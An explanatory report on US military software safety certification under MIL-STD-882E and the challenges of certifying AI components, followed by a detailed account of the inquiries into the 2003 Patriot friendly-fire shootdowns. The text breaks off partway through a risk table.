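# Military software safety certification and what it teaches about assuring autonomous systems

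## What it means to certify weapon software, and who decides

Armed forces use software safety certification to decide whether the software in a weapon, aircraft or vehicle is safe enough to use. Computers have aimed guns, guided missiles and flown aircraft for decades, and a mistake in their programs can kill the crew, friendly troops or civilians. Before a system reaches a unit, engineers list the ways it could cause an accident, estimate how severe and how likely each accident would be, and reduce the risk as far as money, time and the mission allow. An official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

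American practice rests largely on one document, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which engineers call MIL-STD-882E. The first edition dates from 1969. The E marks the current edition, which the department amended in 2023.

A safety certificate for weapon software records an authorized official's judgement, based on the evidence, that the residual risk (the risk left after all the safety measures) is acceptable for a stated use. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk, without giving a number, as risk that the proper authority is "willing to accept without additional mitigation". A certificate does not prove that the software has no faults, and software with known faults can pass if the official judges that they matter little or that something else will catch them. A program can also leave some of the prescribed software analysis undone if it documents the resulting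 risk and the appropriate authority signs to accept it.

An official approves a weapon only for the stated use. Approval to test-fire a missile over an empty range, for example, does not cover firing it near an airline route.

### The basic terms

Suppose a warship carries a gun that, in automatic mode, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles without waiting for a command. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, such as the gun being in automatic mode while a friendly helicopter flies through its field of fire. A *mishap* is an unintended harmful event, such as the gun shooting the helicopter down. That would be a mishap even if every part of the gun worked as designed. Destroying an enemy missile is not a mishap, because that is the gun's purpose.

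*Risk* combines the severity of a mishap with its probability. A *safety-critical function* is one whose failure or incorrect operation will directly cause a mishap in one of the two worst severity classes. For example, the routine that distinguishes a missile from a helicopter is safety-critical, but the one that counts the remaining ammunition probably isn't.

*Verification* means checking that engineers built a system as specified, and *validation* means checking that the system does its intended job. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, a device that blocks a gun whenever a helicopter's transponder answers a radio query may match its specification but fail to protect a helicopter whose transponder is broken.

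*Automated* and *autonomous* are harder to define. In ordinary engineering usage, an automated system carries out fixed steps when a set condition occurs, while an autonomous one chooses its own actions in situations its designers did not list individually. Safety engineers who follow MIL-STD-882E call software autonomous if it controls potentially dangerous hardware and nothing can safely intervene to prevent a mishap. Under American weapons policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For safety purposes, autonomy and machine learning are separate properties. A twenty-line program that fires a gun on a radar signal can be autonomous in the safety engineer's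 sense, while a huge neural network that only offers suggestions to an officer may not be.

A *learned component* is a part of the software whose behaviour comes from training on data. It is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations governed by thousands or even billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To build one that recognizes helicopters, developers collect images that people have labelled as showing a helicopter or not (the training data), run them through the network, measure how wrong the answers are, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights to reduce the error. After many rounds, most of the answers are right. Nobody writes down what a helicopter looks like, so a reviewer can't trace a requirement to the lines of code that carry it out, as they could in a conventional program. The reviewer finds a table of numbers instead, and the closest thing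 to a specification of the network's behaviour is the training data.

That brings in causes of failure that older safety analyses never had to cover. In a talk to defence engineers, *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, Green (2023) listed mislabelled examples, biased data sets, training data that lacks rare situations, and operators who trust the output too much. Whether the component keeps changing also matters. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) takes from the US Federal Aviation Administration a distinction between "learned" AI, which is fixed once training ends, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in use. An official can at least approve a particular version of a fixed network, but if the network adapts in the field, it is not obvious what that approval would cover a month later.

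### The eight elements of the process

The Department of Defense divides the work into eight elements. They follow a typical order, though programs often have to repeat an earlier one.

The process begins when the program manager, the government official responsible for developing and buying the system, writes a plan with the contractor. They specify which requirements apply, how they will manage hazards and who will have to accept the risks. They also set up a hazard tracking system, a shared record of each hazard from discovery to final acceptance.

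The next step is to find the hazards, and the contractor's engineers usually do most of this work. They examine the hardware, the software, the connections between parts, the system's operators and the environment in which they will use it, and they draw on accident records from older systems. The standard describes more than a dozen kinds of detailed analysis and reporting, but each is mandatory only if the government names it in the contract. If it names none, only the standard's definitions and general requirements apply.

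In the third element the engineers rate each hazard. A mishap is *catastrophic* if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant environmental damage or a loss of $10 million or more. *Critical* covers permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital, reversible but significant environmental damage, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million. *Marginal* and *negligible* cover lesser harm. The engineers then pick a probability level and read off the risk:

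| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

"Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. A hazard that could kill someone gets at least a Medium rating, however unlikely the death, unless the designers remove the hazard altogether, and training and warnings do not count as removal.

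This table works poorly for software. Engineers can count how often a type of valve sticks, but they have no comparable record for a newly written function, and the department concedes that estimating its probability of failure is "difficult at best". For software, engineers therefore consider severity and how much control the function has over the hazard, then use the result to decide how much analysis and testing the function needs.

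The fourth element is to look for remedies in a fixed order of preference. For the ship's gun, the best remedy is a design in which the hazard cannot arise. The next best is a change that makes the mishap rarer or less severe, perhaps a narrower field of fire. After that come engineered devices such as the transponder block, then alarms, and finally signs, procedures and training. Programs should avoid relying on that last group alone for hazards in the two worst classes.

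The fifth element is implementing the remedies. The program office weighs cost, feasibility and effectiveness, and the contractor builds what they agree on. The lead systems engineer, who works under the program manager, has day-to-day responsibility within the program office and must apply MIL-STD-882E, according to a summary of Pentagon policy in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024).

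Then the contractor and the government's testers verify that each remedy is in place and validate that it works, by analysis, test, demonstration or inspection. A safety board normally reviews the evidence as well. The armed services add this step to the eight elements through their own rules, which is one reason the route to approval differs from service to service.

The seventh element is risk acceptance. A government official, not the contractor, accepts each risk, and higher risks require more senior officials. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the future users at an equivalent level must also formally agree. This must happen before anyone exposes people or equipment to a known hazard, including at a test firing. A single system may therefore go through several acceptances, each for a particular event and version of the hardware and software, long before it reaches a unit.

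The last element runs for as long as the system exists. The program office keeps the hazard record up to date as the software, the users and the missions change. If an accident or a user's report shows that a risk is worse than the engineers thought, an official has to accept the risk again at its new level.

### Boards, authorities and standards

The US Navy sends weapons to its Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, which reviews the software that controls explosives as well as the explosives themselves. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, the Navy organization that certifies weapons as safe, follows MIL-STD-882E. According to Green, the jobs of a program's safety team include taking the program through the board's reviews, keeping the hazard record, and checking the contractor's work.

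In the US Army, the decision is part of *materiel release*, the process by which the Army clears equipment for its soldiers. The uses a release can cover include demonstrations, tests and training, according to *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. That office is the safety authority for aviation and missile equipment. DSIAC, the Pentagon-sponsored information centre that hosted the briefing, says the office certifies that materiel is safe "when used as intended". The qualification matters because soldiers at war do not always use equipment as its designers intended.

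Aircraft go through a separate airworthiness assessment, in which an authority within each service judges whether the aircraft is safe to fly. When a timely assessment is impossible, the Department of Defense (2024) has airworthiness authorities give commanders a way to fly the mission anyway while taking practical steps to limit the risk. Weapons that concern more than one service go through a joint review. Its manual, listed on the Department of Defense's system safety page, gives the services one set of steps and criteria to follow.

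British practice centers on the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Defence Standard 00-56 covers safety management for defence systems in general, and Defence Standard 00-055 covers their software and other programmable parts. American practice differs in emphasis, in that a contractor can point to a list of completed tasks, while a British contractor has to argue explicitly that the evidence shows the system is safe enough. For autonomous systems, British engineers can also use guidance from a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), though the group does not approve systems.

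NATO's AOP-52 is also guidance, and covers the design and assessment of software in computers that control munitions. The Department of Defense refers American programs to it and to a 2010 joint handbook for help with the software analyses. A later guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), sets out a process for meeting the standard's software requirements. Programs may also adapt the standard if their service formally approves the changes. For example, the Space and Missile Systems Center's *SMC Tailoring of MIL-STD-882E, System Safety* adapts it for military space systems.

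### Testing, law and policy

People often confuse safety certification with three other checks that a weapon has to pass.

Operational testing checks whether a weapon works when used by the people who will fight with it. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says that in the US Air Force, at the basic level, developmental testing centres on safety of flight and whether the design meets its specifications, while operational testing centres on tactics and operating concepts. Results from both can serve as safety evidence. But neither accuracy nor safety guarantees the other, so a gun that hits every target in an operational test may still have a hazard that no test scenario triggered.

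A legal review settles whether the law of war permits a weapon. Lawyers ask, for example, whether it is indiscriminate by nature or causes unnecessary suffering. Legality is separate from safety, since a poisoned bullet is illegal even if it is safe for the soldier who loads it, and a lawful artillery shell might explode in the barrel. Armed forces are under pressure to complete these reviews faster, and *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats the speed of change in battlefield technology as a point that now hardly needs stating.

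The same pressure affects approvals in general. In a memo of 5 November 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and to report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo lists legal reviews separately, with their own route to the Pentagon's lawyers. The idea of a risk of inaction is reasonable enough, because a base without defences against drones is also in danger, and system safety has always worked within limits of time, cost and military need. But the memo changes officials' incentives, because anyone who refuses a request now has to account for the refusal to people outside the program.

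Policy approval concerns whether the department wants a weapon with this much autonomy. The 2023 edition of Directive 3000.09 requires a panel of senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some, including operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks. The warship's gun would probably fall under that exemption and so not need senior policy review, but it would still need full safety certification. According to DeLuca and Vega, the directive also requires system safety and rigorous verification and validation for every weapon it covers.

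### Edition E and the unfinished edition F

MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023, still appears to be in force in late 2026. A commercial standards catalogue lists it, under the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as active and most current. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cited edition E in a 1 May supplement to its safety rules. There is no public sign that edition F has been published, but the last detailed official account of the revision is two years old, so the plans may have changed since.

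Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces Change 1 to a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm. The amendment, which was unrelated to AI, added a definition of civilian harm and listed measures against it among the requirements a program may have to identify. The plan's examples of such measures included a way to abort an attack after launch.

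Work on AI began earlier but has produced less. In January 2021 the Air Force command that maintains the standard drafted an edition F. Green quotes the cover letter's description of existing guidance on machine learning and AI as "woefully lacking". The draft brought AI into the software safety process and defined some tasks for contractors, but its central piece, an "AI criticality index", was still under development. The index was presumably meant to set how much scrutiny an AI function needs.

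The cover letter also said that safety analysis had always assumed deterministic software, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input, and that this assumption no longer held. This seems only partly right. A network whose weights stay fixed after training can be as deterministic as any other program. But even when the weights are fixed, a certifier lacks a written statement of what the network should do in each situation.

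A month after the draft, the Pentagon's standards officials decided to set up a joint working group to consider whether the department should have its own standard. Federal rules favour standards from outside government where they are practical. According to Hales, the group identified 31 candidates, of which only one looked viable, from the engineering society SAE International. The group rejected it in December 2022. Among other faults, the SAE document had no mandatory risk table and did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard. The group's superiors then asked it to canvass outside standards bodies more formally and to work out what was wrong with edition E.

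By October 2024 that second exercise had turned up 62 gaps. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that it was still undecided whether to revise the standard, cancel it, or adopt someone else's. If the group recommended a revision and the department's standards council agreed, the Air Force would write edition F in increments and then move on to edition G.

Guidance on AI has developed alongside the standard. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022) describes how aircraft programs may need to tailor airworthiness criteria when AI supports a safety-critical function. Conference slides from the NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe Pentagon courses on AI system safety that combine edition E with separate guidance on machine learning. Jin and Kapusta (2025), of the Pentagon and the research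 organization MITRE, argue that processes designed for deterministic software can fall short for AI. They propose a framework in which developers support explicit claims about an AI system with evidence, which is closer to the British safety case than to a list of tasks.

The most recent rules, the Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on 8 September. (Department of War is the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense.) They cover modernizing, managing and reusing software across the whole department, and one part covers ordinary code written by AI. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reported that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and that developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified. Reviewers can at least read such code line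 by line. The rules for AI-enabled capabilities are more general, and require each part of the department to work out the risks case by case, check performance before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. The program, its safety board and the accepting official must still settle among themselves how much evidence would be enough to certify a neural network that helps to aim a gun.

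## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003: what the inquiries found

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two allied aircraft and killed all three men aboard. In a third incident, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Armed forces call a mistaken attack on their own or allied forces *fratricide*.

The Army had fielded Patriot in January 1984 and upgraded it several times before the 2003 shootdowns. Its computer recognized missiles by criteria that engineers had programmed, not by patterns learned from data. The incidents therefore show how conventional weapon software can fail after nearly two decades of approved use, even without the added difficulties of machine learning.

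The findings of four inquiries are public. A Royal Air Force board examined the loss of the British Tornado, and US Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, examined the loss of a US Navy F/A-18. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Pentagon independent advice, reviewed Patriot's overall performance. The Army Research Laboratory studied why the Patriot crews acted as they did.

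### How a Patriot battery engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two operators watch the airspace on screens. The battery reports to a battalion headquarters, whose control post passes down orders and a picture of the wider airspace.

The radar detects an object by the echoes of its pulses. The computer uses successive echoes to build a *track*, a running record of the object's position, height and speed, and then classifies the track. A tactical ballistic missile rises and falls in a steep arc. An anti-radiation missile flies straight at the radar because it homes in on the radar's signal, while an aircraft usually follows neither kind of path.

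The battery also sends the object a radio query, known as IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Missiles don't answer, so the computer counts silence as one sign of a missile. An aircraft with a dead transponder therefore can't identify itself as friendly, and the computer is slightly more likely to classify it as a missile.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort a missile in flight. The launchers have their own setting, and a launcher on standby will not fire, even in automatic mode, until someone returns it to ready.

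The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, and the Army's first guidance told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because a ballistic missile leaves too little time for an operator to control each step.

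By 2003 Patriot's main job was defending against ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), the coalition deployed up to 40 American batteries and 22 from other countries. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. Iraq's air force was also grounded, so there was "no reason ever to fire at an airplane", as the physicist Theodore Postol put it in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. But in both shootdowns the operators' screens showed the aircraft as a missile.

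### The Tornado, 22 March

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March Kuwait time (still 22 March in London), just after the pilot began his descent, a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet. The pilot and his navigator died instantly.

The battery that fired had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and a symbol on the screen showed one coming directly at the battery. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the board's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). They fired in self-defence, and the board found they had complied with the rules of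 engagement.

The first contributory factor the board listed was the classification criteria, which were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This looks like a failure of validation rather than verification, because the computer apparently applied its criteria correctly, but they were the wrong criteria for this war.

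Neither the rules of engagement nor the training made up for the broad criteria. The rules let the crew fire at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The board believed that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed.

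The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that it fired by itself. The board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognize the track as a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

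Coalition aircraft used two relevant kinds of IFF, the encrypted Mode 4 and the unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes, possibly because the battery lacked a direct link to headquarters. McCarthy (2013), who re-analyzed the accident in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, points out that this left the battery with a single means of identifying aircraft.

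The British ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have set off a cockpit warning. The airmen could not follow the procedure for aircraft without IFF unless they knew that theirs had failed. Mode 1 codes might not have saved them, since a transponder without power might not have answered in either mode.

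ZG710 followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the board also criticized the planners for not taking account of where the Patriot batteries were or where their missiles could reach. It found the instructions for flying without IFF misleading. The senior officer who reviewed the findings asked for an IFF check with every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning that would cover every type of failure.

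Defence minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the transponder, the broad criteria and the rules of engagement among several factors (Caplin, 2004). This is fair, though the factors were not equally important. The board was certain that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, and thought that a delay probably would have. It said only that most of the other factors had made the engagement more likely.

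### The F-16, 24 March

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but caused no reported casualties, according to the Associated Press.

The crew had left the battery unattended and on automatic while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that they were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. The two accounts differ on how the software classified the F-16. Government Executive reports that it mistook the aircraft for an enemy, while StrategyPage reports that it apparently identified the aircraft as friendly. StrategyPage's version would explain why an unattended battery on automatic did not fire, but StrategyPage is a weak source and there may have been another reason.

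It is also unclear what the pilot believed. The Defense Science Board describes an attack on what looked like an enemy missile site. The National Interest's *Fact* presents the attack as a sign that Air Force pilots had lost patience with Patriot. It quotes Lambeth's history, in which he wrote that aircrews caught by Patriot radars had been taking evasive action and frantically calling the airborne controllers to get the batteries to break their lock.

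### The F/A-18, 2 April

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Near Karbala, the jets passed Patriot batteries protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division.

According to Central Command's summary of its investigation, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the Navy jet for an Iraqi missile. It told the battalion's control post, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also reported a missile and judged that it was itself the target. Each report made the operators more confident. But if both radars were wrong for the same reason, the second report was not independent evidence.

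The control post then ordered the second battery to launch status, and two missiles left the launchers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that Central Command found soldiers had violated procedures for obtaining launch status, but the summary gave no details.

Hawley explains what may have happened. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby, but with the system still in automatic mode, so that they could take a second look before anything fired. When the missile track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. According to Hawley, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it in the rush.

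Neither news report includes how long the operators had to decide, but White had less than 10 seconds. Navy officials told his father that White had reported by radio seeing two missiles launch and had then tried to evade them.

Hawley also disagrees with Central Command about what the radars detected. In his account, the track was false, caused by neither a missile nor a misread aircraft. Investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference between radars. The battery fired a PAC-3, a newer type of missile that steers itself into its target with its own seeker. The PAC-3 searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

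In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol suggests how such a track could arise. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If two similar radars are tracking the same aircraft, one may pick up an echo of the other's pulse and treat it as its own. If that echo arrives 0.1 milliseconds after the echo of its own pulse, the computer places a false object 15 kilometres beyond the real aircraft, because a pulse could travel that extra distance and back in that time. Because the radar points upward, the false object also appears higher than the aircraft. Postol calculates that, at certain aircraft heights and distances between the radars, the false object's speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

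Postol acknowledges in his title that this is a guess. It is consistent with what Robert Riggs, a television reporter, saw while embedded with a Patriot battery. In *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), he describes the screen showing incoming missiles that sometimes did not exist and at other times were friendly aircraft. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a log of the air battle from about 12 hours before the Tornado loss. The log records that a battery in automatic mode had engaged a spurious track: "Missile fired before they could override."

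After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, no longer let them fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, commanders also barred crews from setting launchers to fully automatic and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF. Hawley says that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the war. No more Iraqi missiles came, and the batteries did not fire again.

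### Two reviews of the whole system

The Defense Science Board's task force, which worked from August 2003 to June 2004, judged Patriot a substantial success against its intended targets. Batteries had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight clear successes and one probable one. The task force found a complex chain of failures behind the fratricides and often had too little data to establish the exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

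One problem the task force found was that Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe) had "performed very poorly". This finding was broader than the British board's, which concerned the transponder in one aircraft. With about 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot batteries, even very rare identification failures could be expected to cause an accident. The task force wanted Mode 4 fixed and safe corridors set up as extra protection for returning aircraft.

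It also found that the links between air defence systems and the means of matching their tracks were "simply not there", so a Patriot battery could be very much alone. Commanders had tended to assume that Patriot, the airborne radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships exchanged data and agreed on which track was which.

The last shortfall was in how Patriot operated. The system was largely automatic and its operators were trained to trust its software, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, friendly flights outnumbered the enemy missiles engaged by about 4,000 to one, by the task force's count. The task force recommended giving operators more control over the battery, with new software, displays and training to support this.

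The Army Research Laboratory began its assessment in 2004, at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre. Its staff read the Army's secret inquiry reports, interviewed specialists and watched crews train. Their task was to explain how the air defence branch had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, rather than to reinvestigate each one.

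In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reports that designers automated much of the work and left the operators to handle whatever remained, with little thought about what those tasks were or whether anyone could do them. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The Army then put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, judged Patriot "too lethal" to entrust to crews with such limited training.

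The laboratory recommended building much more expert crews and having soldiers, not the software, make the firing decisions. Hawley has since become less optimistic that people can supervise such systems reliably.

His report is also the source of the widely repeated figure that 18% of Patriot's engagements were fratricides. He counts 11 engagements by American units, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The figure is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target, not the chance that a battery would shoot at a passing aircraft, which was tiny.

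The total of 11 is also open to question. Including the shot at a spurious track in the battle log would raise it to 12 and lower the percentage to 17%. The television programme *60 Minutes*, as quoted in *Patriot = H.A.L.?*, counted attacks on friendly targets in three uses out of 12, or 25%, presumably because it included the F-16. With so few engagements, one more or fewer changes the percentage considerably. Hawley calls the fratricide rate unacceptable, which it is by any of these counts.

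### The warnings before 2003

Several of these faults had appeared before the war. Philip Coyle, who ran the Pentagon's operational testing for most of the Clinton administration, told Government Executive that joint tests in the early 1990s had shown communications problems when air defence units tried to tell friend from foe. In an official report in 1995, he traced problems partly to services and weapons using different message formats and methods for matching tracks.

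Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a military spokesperson as saying that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in a field evaluation in March 2000. Patriot units also mistakenly engaged friendly forces in simulation during an exercise in April 2002, less than a year before the invasion.

The poor performance of IFF was familiar too. The Defense Science Board said it had shown up in many training exercises. An Army briefing written soon after the war cited tests in the same region in which crews had positively identified too few aircraft, partly because queries from so many radars had overloaded the transponders.

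The main evidence for the misclassification of tracks is Hawley's account. He says that a series of operational tests had shown the problem and that software upgrades had not fully fixed it. The test reports are not quoted, but he had access to the Army's inquiries and, because he worked for the Army, had little obvious reason to exaggerate its failings. The exercises the spokesperson described partly support him, since they show that Patriot had engaged the wrong targets, but they do not show that the computer had mistaken aircraft for missiles.

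The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the IFF problems had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Hawley offers several reasons why the other problems persisted until 2003. Patriot's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had left the Army overconfident, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, despite reports of near misses from that war. When tests showed that operators were struggling, evaluators usually called it a training problem to be fixed later, but in most cases nobody fixed it.

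Hawley's most important finding for certification is that the Army knew the software sometimes misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would catch the errors, but never tested whether they could. Procedures and training are the last resort in the order of preference described earlier, and the Army relied on them without evidence that they worked. The published summaries of the British board and the Defense Science Board do not mention a hazard record or any official who had formally accepted the risk of misclassification.

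Between the Gulf War and 2003, the Pentagon spent $3 billion improving Patriot's ability to track and destroy ballistic missiles. According to the Army briefing, the officers who controlled the batteries trained mainly against those missiles over the same 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft declined.

The Army also failed to share information during the war. Douglas (2003), in *Operation Iraqi Freedom*, a paper from the Army's air defence school, found that Patriot units in different parts of the theatre did not tell each other about the anomalies they were seeing. The paper also reported that soldiers knew very little about the tables of settings loaded into Patriot at start-up or how those settings affected the air battle. Crews without that knowledge were poorly placed to question results that depended on the settings.

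The Army responded with a major software upgrade, modified training and a trial of a larger battalion command post. But when it tested the upgrade with soldiers, Hawley reports, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, including dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators found that training had not fully prepared operators for the new software. Yet the request for a conditional materiel release (the Army's clearance for equipment) mostly left these problems out.

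### Where the accounts conflict

The inquiries broadly agree that the crews trusted the software too much and knew too little about the airspace around them, but they disagree on some of the facts. The British board found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The figures may measure different things, perhaps the time available and the time the crew took, but neither the board nor Hawley says so. The difference matters for any remedy that relies on operators, because a person can check a suspicious track with headquarters in a minute but probably not in 10 seconds.

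Accounts of the Tornado's route also conflict. In 2003, Government Executive repeated reports that the aircraft had failed to re-enter Kuwait through the zone cleared for friendly aircraft. The British board later found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights, and that the route was badly planned. The board's account deserves more weight because it had the flight recorder and witness statements from both countries.

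The two explanations of the F/A-18 shootdown call for different remedies. Central Command concluded that operators and software mistook an aircraft for a missile, and the obvious remedy for that is better classification. If Hawley is right that interference between radars produced the track, better classification rules might not be enough, because a false track could move just as a missile would. Engineers would also have to stop the radars from interfering with each other or design the system to recognize the false tracks. Coyle, speaking to Boese before either explanation was public, thought the radar was good enough to tell an aircraft from a missile and wondered whether the software used its data properly.

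Views also differ on how responsible the soldiers were. Central Command found violations of procedure but decided they did not warrant disciplinary action. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

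Much of the evidence is still not public. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, as are the Army inquiry reports that Hawley quotes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary, which gives no reason why the operators mistook the aircraft for a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* mentions a separate investigation by the Army's inspector general, which was still under way at the time.

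Even the comparatively detailed British summary leaves out facts that a software safety engineer would want. It calls the criteria for anti-radiation missiles very broad but does not give the speeds, heights or angles of descent, so outsiders cannot check how closely the Tornado matched them. It also does not state which mode the battery was in. Its description of a crew deciding whether to fire suggests semi-automatic mode, whereas the Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operation during the war as largely automatic.

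## Finding the hazards

Someone must write down a hazard before engineers can design a remedy for it or an official can accept its risk. Hazard analysis is the procedure for finding and recording hazards. Engineers begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of an allied pilot. They list the hazards that could lead to those losses, trace each hazard back to its possible causes, and choose measures against them.

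Engineers search for hazards repeatedly, in more detail as the design takes shape. Early on, the contractor compiles a preliminary hazard list, partly from accident reports and test records of similar systems. A *preliminary hazard analysis* then gives each hazard an initial risk rating and some possible remedies. Under MIL-STD-882E, this analysis has to cover explosives, human error and connections to other systems, among other things. For software, engineers consider commands that the program issues by accident, fails to issue, issues at the wrong time or issues with the wrong magnitude.

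*Functional hazard analysis* examines a system's functions rather than its components. For an air defence unit, engineers list functions such as detecting, classifying, querying and launching. They then ask what would happen if the unit lost each function, performed it badly, or performed it at the wrong time or out of sequence. If the unit can't classify tracks at all, a missile may get through. If it classifies them wrongly, an aircraft may appear on the screen as a missile. The analysis identifies which functions are safety-critical and which hardware, software or people carry them out. Because engineers examine functions one at a time, they can miss harm that arises when two functions each work correctly but interact badly.

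Engineers can choose from different techniques to trace causes in more depth. If the contract names none, the contractor proposes one and the program manager approves it, according to the Department of Defense. The choice matters because each technique prompts engineers to look for different things.

### Rating the hazard

Suppose one hazard of an air defence unit much like a Patriot battery is that it engages a friendly aircraft. The mishap occurs if the missile hits, but the crew can still abort the missile in flight. The mishap's severity is easy to rate as catastrophic because people could die.

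The probability is harder to assign, partly because MIL-STD-882E defines each level twice, once for a single item and once for the whole fleet. The last column of the table below shows the risk level for a catastrophic mishap.

| Level | One item, over its life | Whole fleet | Risk |
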